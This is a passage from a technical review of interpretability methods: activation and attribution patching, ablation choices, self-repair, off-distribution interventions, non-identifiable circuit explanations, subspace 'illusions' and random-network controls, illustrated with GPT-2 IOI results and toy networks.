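Interactions between two components have the opposite sign from those in the tables above. If A and B feed an AND gate, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If they feed an OR gate, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is +1.

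In one task, GPT-2 small completes a range of years, as in "from the year 1732 to the year 17", with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the model's preference for later years by 0.374 logits, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other, so the single ablations understate their combined effect.

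A head's interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which particular heads it depends on. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, as a stand-in would, but ablating all three name movers changes their noising effects by at most 0.02. Conversely, head 11.2 has an interaction of only 0.002, and denoising and noising give nearly the same result: it hurts performance by about 0.36. But once the name movers are ablated, it helps by 0.24. A zero interaction therefore justifies treating a patching score as the component's effect in the two states tested, with the bypass fully clean or fully corrupted, but not necessarily in other states, such as the one produced by ablating the name movers.

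Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Surprisingly, doing the same to all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, and the larger ablation does less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so without the circuit those heads push the model towards the wrong name.

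This matters because testing a circuit for faithfulness means noising everything outside it while keeping the circuit clean. The loss of 1.44 measures how far the circuit falls short of the full model, but it doesn't show that the outside heads do harm once the circuit fails.

### Approximation error in attribution patching

All the results so far come from exact patches. In large models, researchers often use Nanda's *attribution patching* instead, because exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching computes the slope of the output with respect to every component's activation in a single backward pass (the procedure that calculates gradients during training). It then multiplies each slope by the change δ that the patch would make:

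estimated effect = slope · δ

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out the error when it doesn't:

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H again contains second derivatives of the output, and the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's size. The interaction multiplies the component's change by the change in its bypass, while this error multiplies the component's change by itself, so either can be zero when the other is large. In the AND network, the output is linear in *m*, so attribution patching gives both effects exactly, as 0 and 1, even though the interaction is 1. If the output is m² + b, both exact effects are 1 and there is no interaction. But the slope with respect to *m* is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so each estimate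 is off by 1.

Better estimates can't determine which exact effect a study should report. Zhang and Wang describe activation patching as copying clean values into a corrupted run. A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), instead copies values from the other prompt into the clean run. Both papers call the result the true effect. For head 9.9, Vaidyanathan and colleagues give 2.575 for the first effect and 0.294 for the second.

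The approximation error itself is easier to reduce. Zhang and Wang compute the term ½ δᵀHδ by differentiating the slope once more in the direction of the patch, which costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. For large patches, they split δ into several steps and correct each one. They report the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of all exact effects:

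| Model and task | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia (410 million), IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion), recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Pythia, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots. Neither version helps much for Gemma-2, although taking five steps should reduce the theoretical upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of 25. Even after that reduction, the bound can be too loose to guarantee a small error.

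Zhang and Wang also use the correction term to flag doubtful estimates, by dividing its size by the size of the estimate. In Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the ratio works better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which to reject.

Researchers had previously looked for the error in the patched component's own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error arises in later layers, and researchers can calculate it without knowing what those layers do.

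Head 4.11 has both problems. On Zhang and Wang's IOI prompts, it ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it up to 12th. On Vaidyanathan and colleagues' prompts, its effect is 0.451 under noising and 0.001 under denoising. Every patch there was exact, so a better approximation would not remove the difference.

Zhang and colleagues correct attribution patching with even less theory. On a single prompt, they patch a small sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error, because many components' errors have the same sign. For neurons in Gemma-2, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts, corrections learned from other prompts of the same task reduced the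 error by 75% to 79% on fact recall. They caution that accurate scores for single components don't make a circuit faithful, as one would expect if components interact.

### What the derivations leave to be found out

NIE = PIE + INT is an algebraic identity that holds for any component a researcher can set separately from the rest of the network. The curvature bound requires an additive residual stream and smooth operations, and the formula for attribution patching's error requires smoothness near the patch. A researcher can check all these conditions from the architecture. None of the proofs involves names, copying or how training produced the circuit, so they are an example of a theory of a method that is separate from a theory of the network.

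The effect sizes had to be measured in GPT-2 because the same task produces very different interactions in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. These measurements don't require an explanation of the network, so a researcher who knows nothing about name movers can run the four passes for head 9.9 and discover that its score depends heavily on the state of the other heads.

To explain the interactions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also relied on the original IOI study for its corrupted prompts without a repeated name, its ablations of whole groups of heads, and its sorting of heads by function. Such functional groups may not exist in other models or for other tasks. Without those earlier findings, the positive interactions of heads 8.6 and 10.7 would look alike, although one head helps find the right name and the other pushes the output away from it.

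*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a way to decide whether a study needs to model interactions between components. The researcher fits a model in which effects simply add up, then tests its predictions on interventions that were not used to fit it. The researcher adds terms for pairs of components only if the predictions are poor and the pair terms improve them. For refusals in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, an additive model with a small calibration explained 98.3% of the variance in the new interventions, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the most useful of the three pair terms tested was the one between name movers and negative name movers.

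This test also works without an account of the mechanism, but someone has to choose the components first. Erramilli calls that choice a hypothesis that the model's responses alone can't supply. In GPT-2 small, the groups came from the earlier IOI study.

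## Why patching and ablation can give different answers

Patching and ablation can both be accurate and still disagree about causal importance, even when no component compensates for another. Causal importance is therefore not a single quantity like mass, where a disagreement between two instruments would mean that at least one was wrong. Khemais proves that such disagreements can occur in an idealised network. The proof is in a single-author preprint that tests its predictions only on small transformers trained for synthetic tasks, but the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

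### Contrast and level

In Khemais's model, the network chooses between two answers according to whether its output, a single number, is above or below zero. Each component adds a term to the residual stream, and these terms also add up in the output. If c₁(x) is what component 1 contributes on input x, then

output(x) = rest(x) + c₁(x) + c₂(x) + …

Patching component 1 from input A into the run on input B replaces c₁(B) with c₁(A), while ablating it on B removes c₁(B):

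change from patching = c₁(A) − c₁(B)

change from ablation = −c₁(B)

So patching measures the contrast between two inputs, and ablation measures the level on one of them.

Suppose two components each add +2 on A and −0.5 on B, and nothing else contributes. The outputs are +4 and −1, so the network gives different answers to A and B. This is what happens when a researcher intervenes on one of the two components:

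| Intervention on one component | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −1 |
| Patching in its value from the other input | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Zero ablation | +2 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation, with the average of its two values (+0.75) | +2.75 | +0.25 |

Patching flips the answer on B, but zero ablation flips neither answer. A researcher would correctly conclude from patching that either component is enough to change the decision, and from zero ablation that the network can do without either of them.

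Patching changes the output by 2.5 in both directions, so there is no interaction with the rest of the network. Such an interaction made the results for head 9.9 depend on direction. This network also has no self-repair, though someone might suspect it if they saw only that a component flips the answer when patched but seems dispensable when ablated.

Ablation can also have an effect when patching has none. For example, a third component could contribute +5 on both inputs while the rest of the network subtracts 5. Patching this component does nothing, because its value is the same on both inputs. Ablating it lowers the outputs to −1 and −6, which flips the answer on A.

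On any one prompt, editing a component's weights has the same effect as making the matching change to its output. In five small networks, the two differed by less than 0.00001 logits. Whether patching and ablation agree on a given prompt therefore depends on the value that replaces the original output, not on the distinction Khemais draws between changing activations in a single run and editing the weights behind every run.

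### What the model assumes, and how it fared in tests

The two formulas assume that components contribute along fixed directions that add up, that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, and that the decision depends linearly on the final residual stream. None of these assumptions concerns what the components compute, so the result belongs to a theory of the method. The second assumption is usually false in a transformer, because ablating a head changes the input to every later component. Khemais derives an exact formula for the resulting error when a head feeds the MLP of its own layer and no further layers follow.

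For the tests, Khemais trained five four-layer transformers to look up values. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, followed by one of two markers and a query. After one marker, the query is the key to look up, while after the other it is a different key, which the network must first translate back using a fixed code.

Another network of the same kind provides the most direct comparison. Patching its first MLP recovered a median of 104% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais ablated that MLP by editing its weights, the network still answered 57% of the prompts correctly.

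The larger test measures how well the additive model predicts a network's output after an ablation. It covers 39 configurations, which are all the combinations of the components that a patching search had found in the five networks. For each one, Khemais measured the largest gap, in logits, between predicted and actual output, and how often the predicted answer matched the actual one. The rank correlation between these two measures was −0.83, so configurations with larger gaps tended to have fewer matching answers. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because both measures compare the same prediction with the same network.

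The first 14 configurations also seemed to show a threshold, since those the model described well all had gaps below 6.78 logits and those it described badly all had gaps above 9.95. When Khemais applied this rule to all 39 configurations, nine broke it, including six of the 25 new ones, and seven fell in the supposedly empty range between the two values. Khemais withdrew the threshold but kept the correlation, which was −0.85 on the new configurations alone and −0.90 on 15 configurations of one network trained for a second task. The theory therefore identifies a quantity to watch but gives no cutoff for when it is too large.

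In one of the five networks, ablating a second component reversed the result. With one head ablated, the network wrongly translated the query on 93% of the prompts where it should have read it directly, but still correctly answered 96% of the prompts that required translation. With the MLP in the same layer also ablated, it correctly answered 99.7% of the direct-reading prompts but failed to translate on 98% of the translation prompts. A researcher who ablated only the head would have expected the wrong kind of failure from ablating both.

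In a companion preprint, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tried both interventions on IOI in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a pair of prompts about Anna and Mike, patching six heads recovered the whole difference between them, but setting the same heads to zero left 76% of it. For Sarah and Tom, patching six components recovered almost the whole difference, and ablating them left 17%. Patching and ablation had different effects on all five name pairs. These results show that the two methods disagree in a real model, but they don't confirm the theory's formulas, because the theory doesn't predict how much the methods should disagree.

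### Self-repair

In the additive model, ablating one component doesn't change what the others do, but in trained language models later components do respond. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early example. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar response from whole layers in Chinchilla, a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated an attention layer, later layers partly compensated for it, which they called the *Hydra effect*.

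Rushing and Nanda examined this more systematically in *Explorations of self-repair in language models* (2024). They found that the amount of repair varies between inputs and concluded that it probably has no single mechanism. One cause they identified is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later components read it. If an ablation shrinks the stream from length 10 to length 8, normalisation makes everything that remains a quarter larger than it would have been without the ablation. Another cause is a small set of late neurons that normally counteract what an earlier head writes. When that head is ablated, they counteract less, which looks like repair.

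Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with their zebra finch example. But the birds recovered from permanent damage over time, whereas a language model compensates within a single run while its weights stay the same. Training has already fixed how the later components respond to an ablation. It is unclear whether they respond in proportion to the missing signal or become active only when it is lost.

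An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these two possibilities, because it tests only one replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal gradually. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one asserted fact, such that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the value *v* of such a neuron along a scale they call the *dose*:

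dose λ = (v − m) / (own value − m)

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its own value, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it its value from the other statement. At each dose, they measured how much various later units contributed to the right verdict. If a unit switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it responds in proportion, the contribution should follow a straight line:

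contribution = baseline + γ · λ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the unit contributed less to the right verdict when the earlier signal was stronger. They call these 52 units *counterweights*. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2 contributes negatively to the right verdict when nothing has been changed. As they weakened the earlier signal, the neuron's contribution rose to zero and then became positive.

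Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of up to 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues point out that other smooth curves could fit as well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on IOI in GPT-2 small followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

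On this account, most apparent repair is opposition that was already present and that the ablation releases. That would make repair more predictable than Rushing and Nanda's results suggested. However, the evidence from the larger models comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because those units' weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They also say their findings don't rule out a component that does almost nothing until an ablation activates it.

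A single ablation is a poor way to find backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their ablation effects in the intact model, then by how much those effects grew after the three name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time in the first ranking, barely better than chance, and 94% of the time in the second. However, the second ranking requires already knowing which heads to remove.

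### Choosing the replacement value

Two kinds of ablation can also disagree because they can apply different doses. In the two-component example, a component has the value +2 on input A and −0.5 on input B. Setting it to zero moves it 80% of the way to its other value on A (a dose of −0.6) but only 20% of the way on B (a dose of +0.6). Mean ablation sets it to the midpoint, +0.75, which is halfway on both inputs.

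Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose varies widely in real ablations. Mean ablation lands at the midpoint on average if the reference set is balanced, but it can go far beyond the natural range on pairs whose two values are close together. The largest dose they measured had a magnitude of 5.1, which means that the inserted average was 5.1 times as far from the midpoint as the neuron's own value. Resample ablation with statements from the same task has a roughly even chance of changing little or producing a full swap, depending on whether the inserted value comes from a statement with the same verdict or the opposite one.

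Patching can also reverse a distinction between inputs, while replacing components with constants can remove the distinction but not reverse it. In the example, patching both components swaps the outputs, so A gives −1 and B gives +4. Setting both components to any fixed values makes the outputs equal, because the components no longer differ between A and B.

The type of ablation also matters for whole circuits, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024). For example, ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by 0.46 when Wang and colleagues used averages, but by 1.44 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from single corrupted prompts. The two teams also used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Still, researchers who report a figure such as 87% need to say what they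 put in place of the ablated heads.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) try to justify one choice of ablation by starting with the question an ablation should answer, which is how well the model could do on a task if a component carried no information about the particular input. An ablation can hurt performance by removing information that later components need (*deletion*) or by inserting misleading information (*spoofing*). Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one or leave the network in an incoherent state. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the component's information.

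*Optimal ablation* therefore replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Even a random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Li and Janson find the best constant by starting at the component's average and running gradient descent. In the two-component example, with squared error as the loss, the best constant is the average, +0.75, but the best constant and the average can differ when the rest of the network is nonlinear.

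Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with three common alternatives on IOI in GPT-2 small. They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which inserts values from a matched prompt with different names.

| Ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this one, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
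|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage under the other three methods. This follows from their definition, because the best constant deletes as much information about the input as zero or the mean does. Their definition makes optimal ablation a good example of a method with a stated estimand.

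The result of optimal ablation still depends on the set of prompts. On IOI sentences, the best constant can still encode that a name is repeated, just as an average over those sentences would. Later components can also still compensate for the ablated one, so optimal ablation doesn't remove self-repair. The best constant also need not be a value the component would ever produce.

### Activations outside the normal range

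Researchers usually want to know how a network works on ordinary inputs, but an intervention can put it into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can take activations outside their natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

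Inserting a head's complete output from another prompt avoids this problem for the head itself. But the residual stream then combines that output with what the network computed from the original prompt, and that combination might not occur on any ordinary prompt.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in three common procedures: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The methods can still be valid, because a shift can't affect the output if later layers don't respond to the direction in which the activation moved. Such a shift is harmless for most claims about behaviour, though not necessarily for claims about the individual weights involved.

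A shift in activations becomes a problem when it activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs don't. Grant and colleagues built a network with three units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit, class B inputs activate none, and neither class activates the third. If we add the average difference between the classes' activations to the activations for two class B inputs, the network classifies both as A. The first unit is active for one of them, as it is for some ordinary class A inputs, but only the third unit is active for the other. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would count both as successes, although the second shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

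The same network shows a problem with averaging activations. Its class A inputs produce two different activation patterns, each of which leads to the answer A. Halfway between the two patterns, all three units are inactive, so the network does not classify the average of its class A activations as A. Mean ablation can fail in the same way when a component has several distinct activation patterns.

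Some effects of altered activations may stay hidden during testing. Grant and colleagues added another input to the network to represent context. At low values of this input, the altered activations still led to the intended answer. Above 0.75, they led to a third class, which the context input alone would not have triggered until it reached 1. A researcher who tested only low values would have missed this, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

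To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues trained distributed alignment search to keep altered activations close to natural ones with the same values for the relevant variables. In a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. But staying closer to natural activations doesn't guarantee that silent parts remain silent, and Grant and colleagues have no general test for which shifts are harmful.

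### Which claim each intervention supports

"This component is important" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the replacement. The interventions support different claims:

| Intervention | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Patching from a matched prompt | The difference between the component's values on these two prompts changes the output by this much |
| Zero ablation | The output depends on what the component writes, including anything it writes on every prompt |
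| Mean ablation | The output depends on how the component departs from its average over the reference set |
| Resample ablation | The output depends on the component having its value for this prompt instead of one from another prompt |
| Optimal ablation | On these prompts, even the best constant replacement costs this much |
| Weight edit | A model with this edit behaves this way on the prompts tested |

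All these claims concern a network whose later components have responded to the change. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know. A developer who plans to remove a behaviour by editing the weights should count self-repair as part of the result, since the edited model will also compensate when it is used. Someone who wants to know what a name mover head contributes directly to the answer in the intact model can instead use path patching, so that the change reaches only the output. This method leaves out what the head contributes through later components.

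## Whether a passed test singles out one explanation

Once a researcher has fixed the prompts, the component, the replacement value and the output measure, a patching effect has one true value, and running the patch measures it. The explanations researchers build on such effects may not be unique, because several can pass the same test. A theory of the methods would therefore have to be much stronger to guarantee the one right explanation than to guarantee true effects.

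Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations of the same behaviour, in the same style, as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They think researchers mostly assume identifiability, so they tested that assumption on networks small enough for an exhaustive search.

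### Searching a small network exhaustively

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two possible algorithms are:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, both brackets in the first formula are 1, while both in the second are 0. An explanation of the network has to specify which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

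Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they listed every possible circuit, removed the rest of the network, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram of the same example gives 25 distinct explanations for this strategy, so the total presumably depends on what counts as distinct.)

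The algorithm-first strategy starts from a formula and searches for groups of neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. For just two formulas, the search found a total of 159 ways to assign the steps to neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

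An exhaustive search isn't feasible in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat, because adding a neuron that does nothing to a valid circuit produces a larger valid circuit, which counts as a second explanation. The result for the two formulas is harder to dismiss, because the formulas describe different steps. The network might compute both sets of steps, but then a perfect score for one formula doesn't show that it is the only algorithm the network uses.

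### Why redundancy leaves several circuits standing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains with a much smaller example how several circuits can pass. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. Either node is enough to make the output equal X, so A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass the usual faithfulness test. Setting one node by hand gives more information:

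| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B only | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |

A circuit containing only A predicts that setting B has no effect, but setting B in the full network changes the output to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test. Preferring smaller circuits here would mean discarding the right answer, and it still wouldn't help us choose between A and B, because they play identical roles in the network.

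The general framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. A researcher chooses which questions *q* to ask, which explanations to consider, and how to measure a wrong answer. The score of an explanation is then

L(e) = average over q of the error between the network's answer and e's answer

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest score. More data can't separate explanations whose true scores are equal, but asking more kinds of question can. If at least one explanation answers everything correctly, extra questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but can't enlarge it.

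This result about methods holds for any network, but applying it requires knowing which questions to add. The choice is obvious with two nodes, but nobody has a list of the combinations to try in a language model with backup heads.

### A direction that changes the output by another route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains how distributed alignment search can find a direction that has the expected effect when patched even though the network doesn't normally use it.

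A patch along a direction works if the activations of the two prompts differ along it and if moving along it changes the output. These two properties can come from different places:

- A *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts, but later components ignore it.
- A *dormant* direction affects the output, but its value hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

Suppose the disconnected direction is the horizontal axis and the dormant direction is the vertical axis. Ordinary activations then all lie on a horizontal line, and a patch along a diagonal moves an activation off that line. The prompts' activations differ only horizontally, which has no effect, but the patch turns part of that difference into vertical movement, which changes the output. If the patched direction is at angle α to the horizontal, the vertical movement is proportional to cos α · sin α, so it is greatest at 45 degrees.

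A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show this. On input *x*, the neurons have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is

0 · (neuron 1) + 2 · (neuron 2) + 1 · (neuron 3) = x

Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Here is what happens when we patch from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
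|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 completely | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the diagonal between neurons 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The diagonal patch produces the same output as patching neuron 3, without changing neuron 3's value. Replacing one direction within neurons 1 and 2 changes the output, even though replacing both neurons completely does not.

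Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. The layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and is not part of the known circuit. For comparison, they searched the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

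| Where they patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but changed little in the residual stream. On ordinary IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads wrote to the residual stream direction, while the MLP layer didn't.

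They expect such directions to be common, though they don't prove it. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Some of these will usually carry information that merely passes by in the residual stream. They advise searching the residual stream itself, where no information can bypass the patch, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

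Patches along such directions can also change facts. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the search found directions along which patching often replaced one answer with the other, as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Removing the ignored part of these directions eliminated the effect. Makelov and colleagues prove that for each such patch, some weight edit has the same effect on the layer's output at that token. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them. It also weakens the argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored.

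### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In the longer version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) conclude that the aims of manipulating a behaviour and attributing it to a subspace can diverge. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that the patches have these effects but reject the word "illusion", because they think the directions reflect how the network represents information.

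Their best argument is that the three-neuron network can be described in another way. Its output is also

(neuron 1 + neuron 2) − (neuron 1 − neuron 2) + neuron 3

On ordinary inputs, each of the three terms has size *x*, so the network computes x − x + x. Patching the first term with *x′* gives x′ − x + x = x′, and patching the last gives x − x + x′ = x′. Both routes copy the input, and none of the three terms is dormant. Only the choice of axes has changed, and there is no reason in linear algebra to prefer one choice over another.

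Anyone who calls neuron 2 dormant already assumes that neurons are the right units. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues have a reason to prefer the residual stream direction, because Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads send the position signal that the name mover heads read. That reason comes from knowledge of the network, since the patching formula works equally well for both directions.

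Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. In the toy network, removing that part from neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the diagonal, the suspect direction, so the accepted direction would look worse.

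These figures are low only because the remainder is shorter than 1, which shrinks the patch. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5 for both directions. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes the illusion. A weaker form of their objection still holds, because the toy output depends on a single direction, so the rescaled test gives the same result for the accepted direction and the suspect one. In GPT-2 small, where the MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, the test did distinguish the two places.

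Another objection is that the effect in the MLP layer is too small to matter. Patching along the direction in that layer changed which name the model gave the higher probability in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues see 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can mislead: if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference roughly halves but the prediction stays the same.

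The paper's 2024 conference version, also co-written by Geiger, argues that accuracy is the misleading measure for a single component. Four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so changing one contribution may not be enough to reverse the answer. An experiment in the reply by Wu and colleagues supports this. When they searched single heads in layer 8, accuracy was 0% even for heads 8.6 and 8.10, but leaving those two out of a search over all the layer's heads caused the largest drops in accuracy. If accuracy can be 0% for heads that carry the signal, an accuracy of 4.2% doesn't show that the MLP direction has no real effect.

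The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this only tests the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", which many directions could satisfy. They want researchers to train on many examples and test on new ones. Makelov and colleagues also suggest that the illusion is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But testing on new examples doesn't always remove the illusion. It still appeared in the IOI experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and a new sentence template.

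### Explanations found in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, in which some regions of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis involved many comparisons but didn't correct for the increased chance of a false positive.

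A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon. Probes have still recovered information from such networks, and sparse autoencoders have found seemingly interpretable features in them. Sutter and colleagues also aligned such networks with algorithms by using unrestricted maps.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an interpretability method as a statistical estimator, a procedure that infers an explanation from a limited sample and so has an error. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and on B randomised versions of it, then calculates

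p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained network must beat every random version to get this value. If one random version does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

Twenty random versions are therefore enough for one test but not for many. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and uses the simplest correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Each head needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which requires at least 2,879 random versions. Without a correction, about seven heads would pass by luck even if none of them did anything relevant.

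Random controls changed the results of three probing experiments. In one, on the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did better than guessing, but no layer was reliably better than 100 random versions. In another, on parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better than the random versions.

The control for place locations kept a small Pythia model's trained input token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers explained more than the random ones. The probe therefore correctly detected geographical information in the input vectors, but without the control, a researcher might have attributed all of it to the later layers.

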